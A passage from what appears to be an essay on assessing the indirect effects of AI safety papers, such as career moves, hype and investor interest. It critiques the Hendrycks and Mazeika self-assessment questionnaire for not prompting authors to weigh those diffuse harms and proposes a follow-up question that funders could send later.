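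The authors' later careers need the longest follow-up. An assessor could record whether they work on safety, capabilities or both one, two and three years after publication. The three researchers who left Epoch AI to found Mechanize would have appeared in such a record within months. The paper may not have caused an author's move to a laboratory, so it would help to ask what other offers the author had. The record should also include students and readers whom the paper drew into the field, where the assessor can identify them.

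Almost nobody outside the field will read most papers, so a few lines on their diffuse effects are enough. A fuller record makes sense for work that comes with a press campaign, that laboratories adopt, or that investors have already begun to quote. A researcher may know exactly how a method could improve a model but have no idea what venture capitalists read. For diffuse effects, this weakens the claim, which Lev and Keren discuss in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, that scientists alone should deal with the risks of misuse because they are best placed to judge them. A large funder can compare hundreds of projects and has less reason than the researchers to be lenient. Douglas suggests an outside agency that would advise on how people are likely to use new research, which would also spare each laboratory and journal from doing this separately.

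The best-known guidance is a questionnaire by Hendrycks and Mazeika, with 15 questions for safety researchers to answer about their own papers. It is strong on technical side effects, with questions on whether the work helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and on how it improves safety more than capabilities. One question concerns diffuse effects, but only those that reduce risk. The tenth question, on how the work might hasten general capabilities or the onset of catastrophic risks, is broad enough to include hype, and *SuperHF* used it that way, but its wording doesn't prompt researchers to consider money or recruits. In one worked example, about a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, the answer to this question is that the researchers had sped up a software library used to run GPT-2.

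The questionnaire also makes it easier to claim diffuse benefits than to notice diffuse harms. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers should not have to prove a direct link between their work and the prevention of a particular disaster, because safety depends on many indirect causes. Their example, which covers a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, lists "field-building through creating a metric" among the benefits. A metric that attracts safety researchers can also attract investors and capabilities researchers, as METR's did, but the questionnaire has no entry for this effect.

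One more question would correct this: who outside safety research is likely to use the result, and how? Authors fill in the questionnaire before anyone has read the paper, so a funder could send the same question again two years later and compare the answers.
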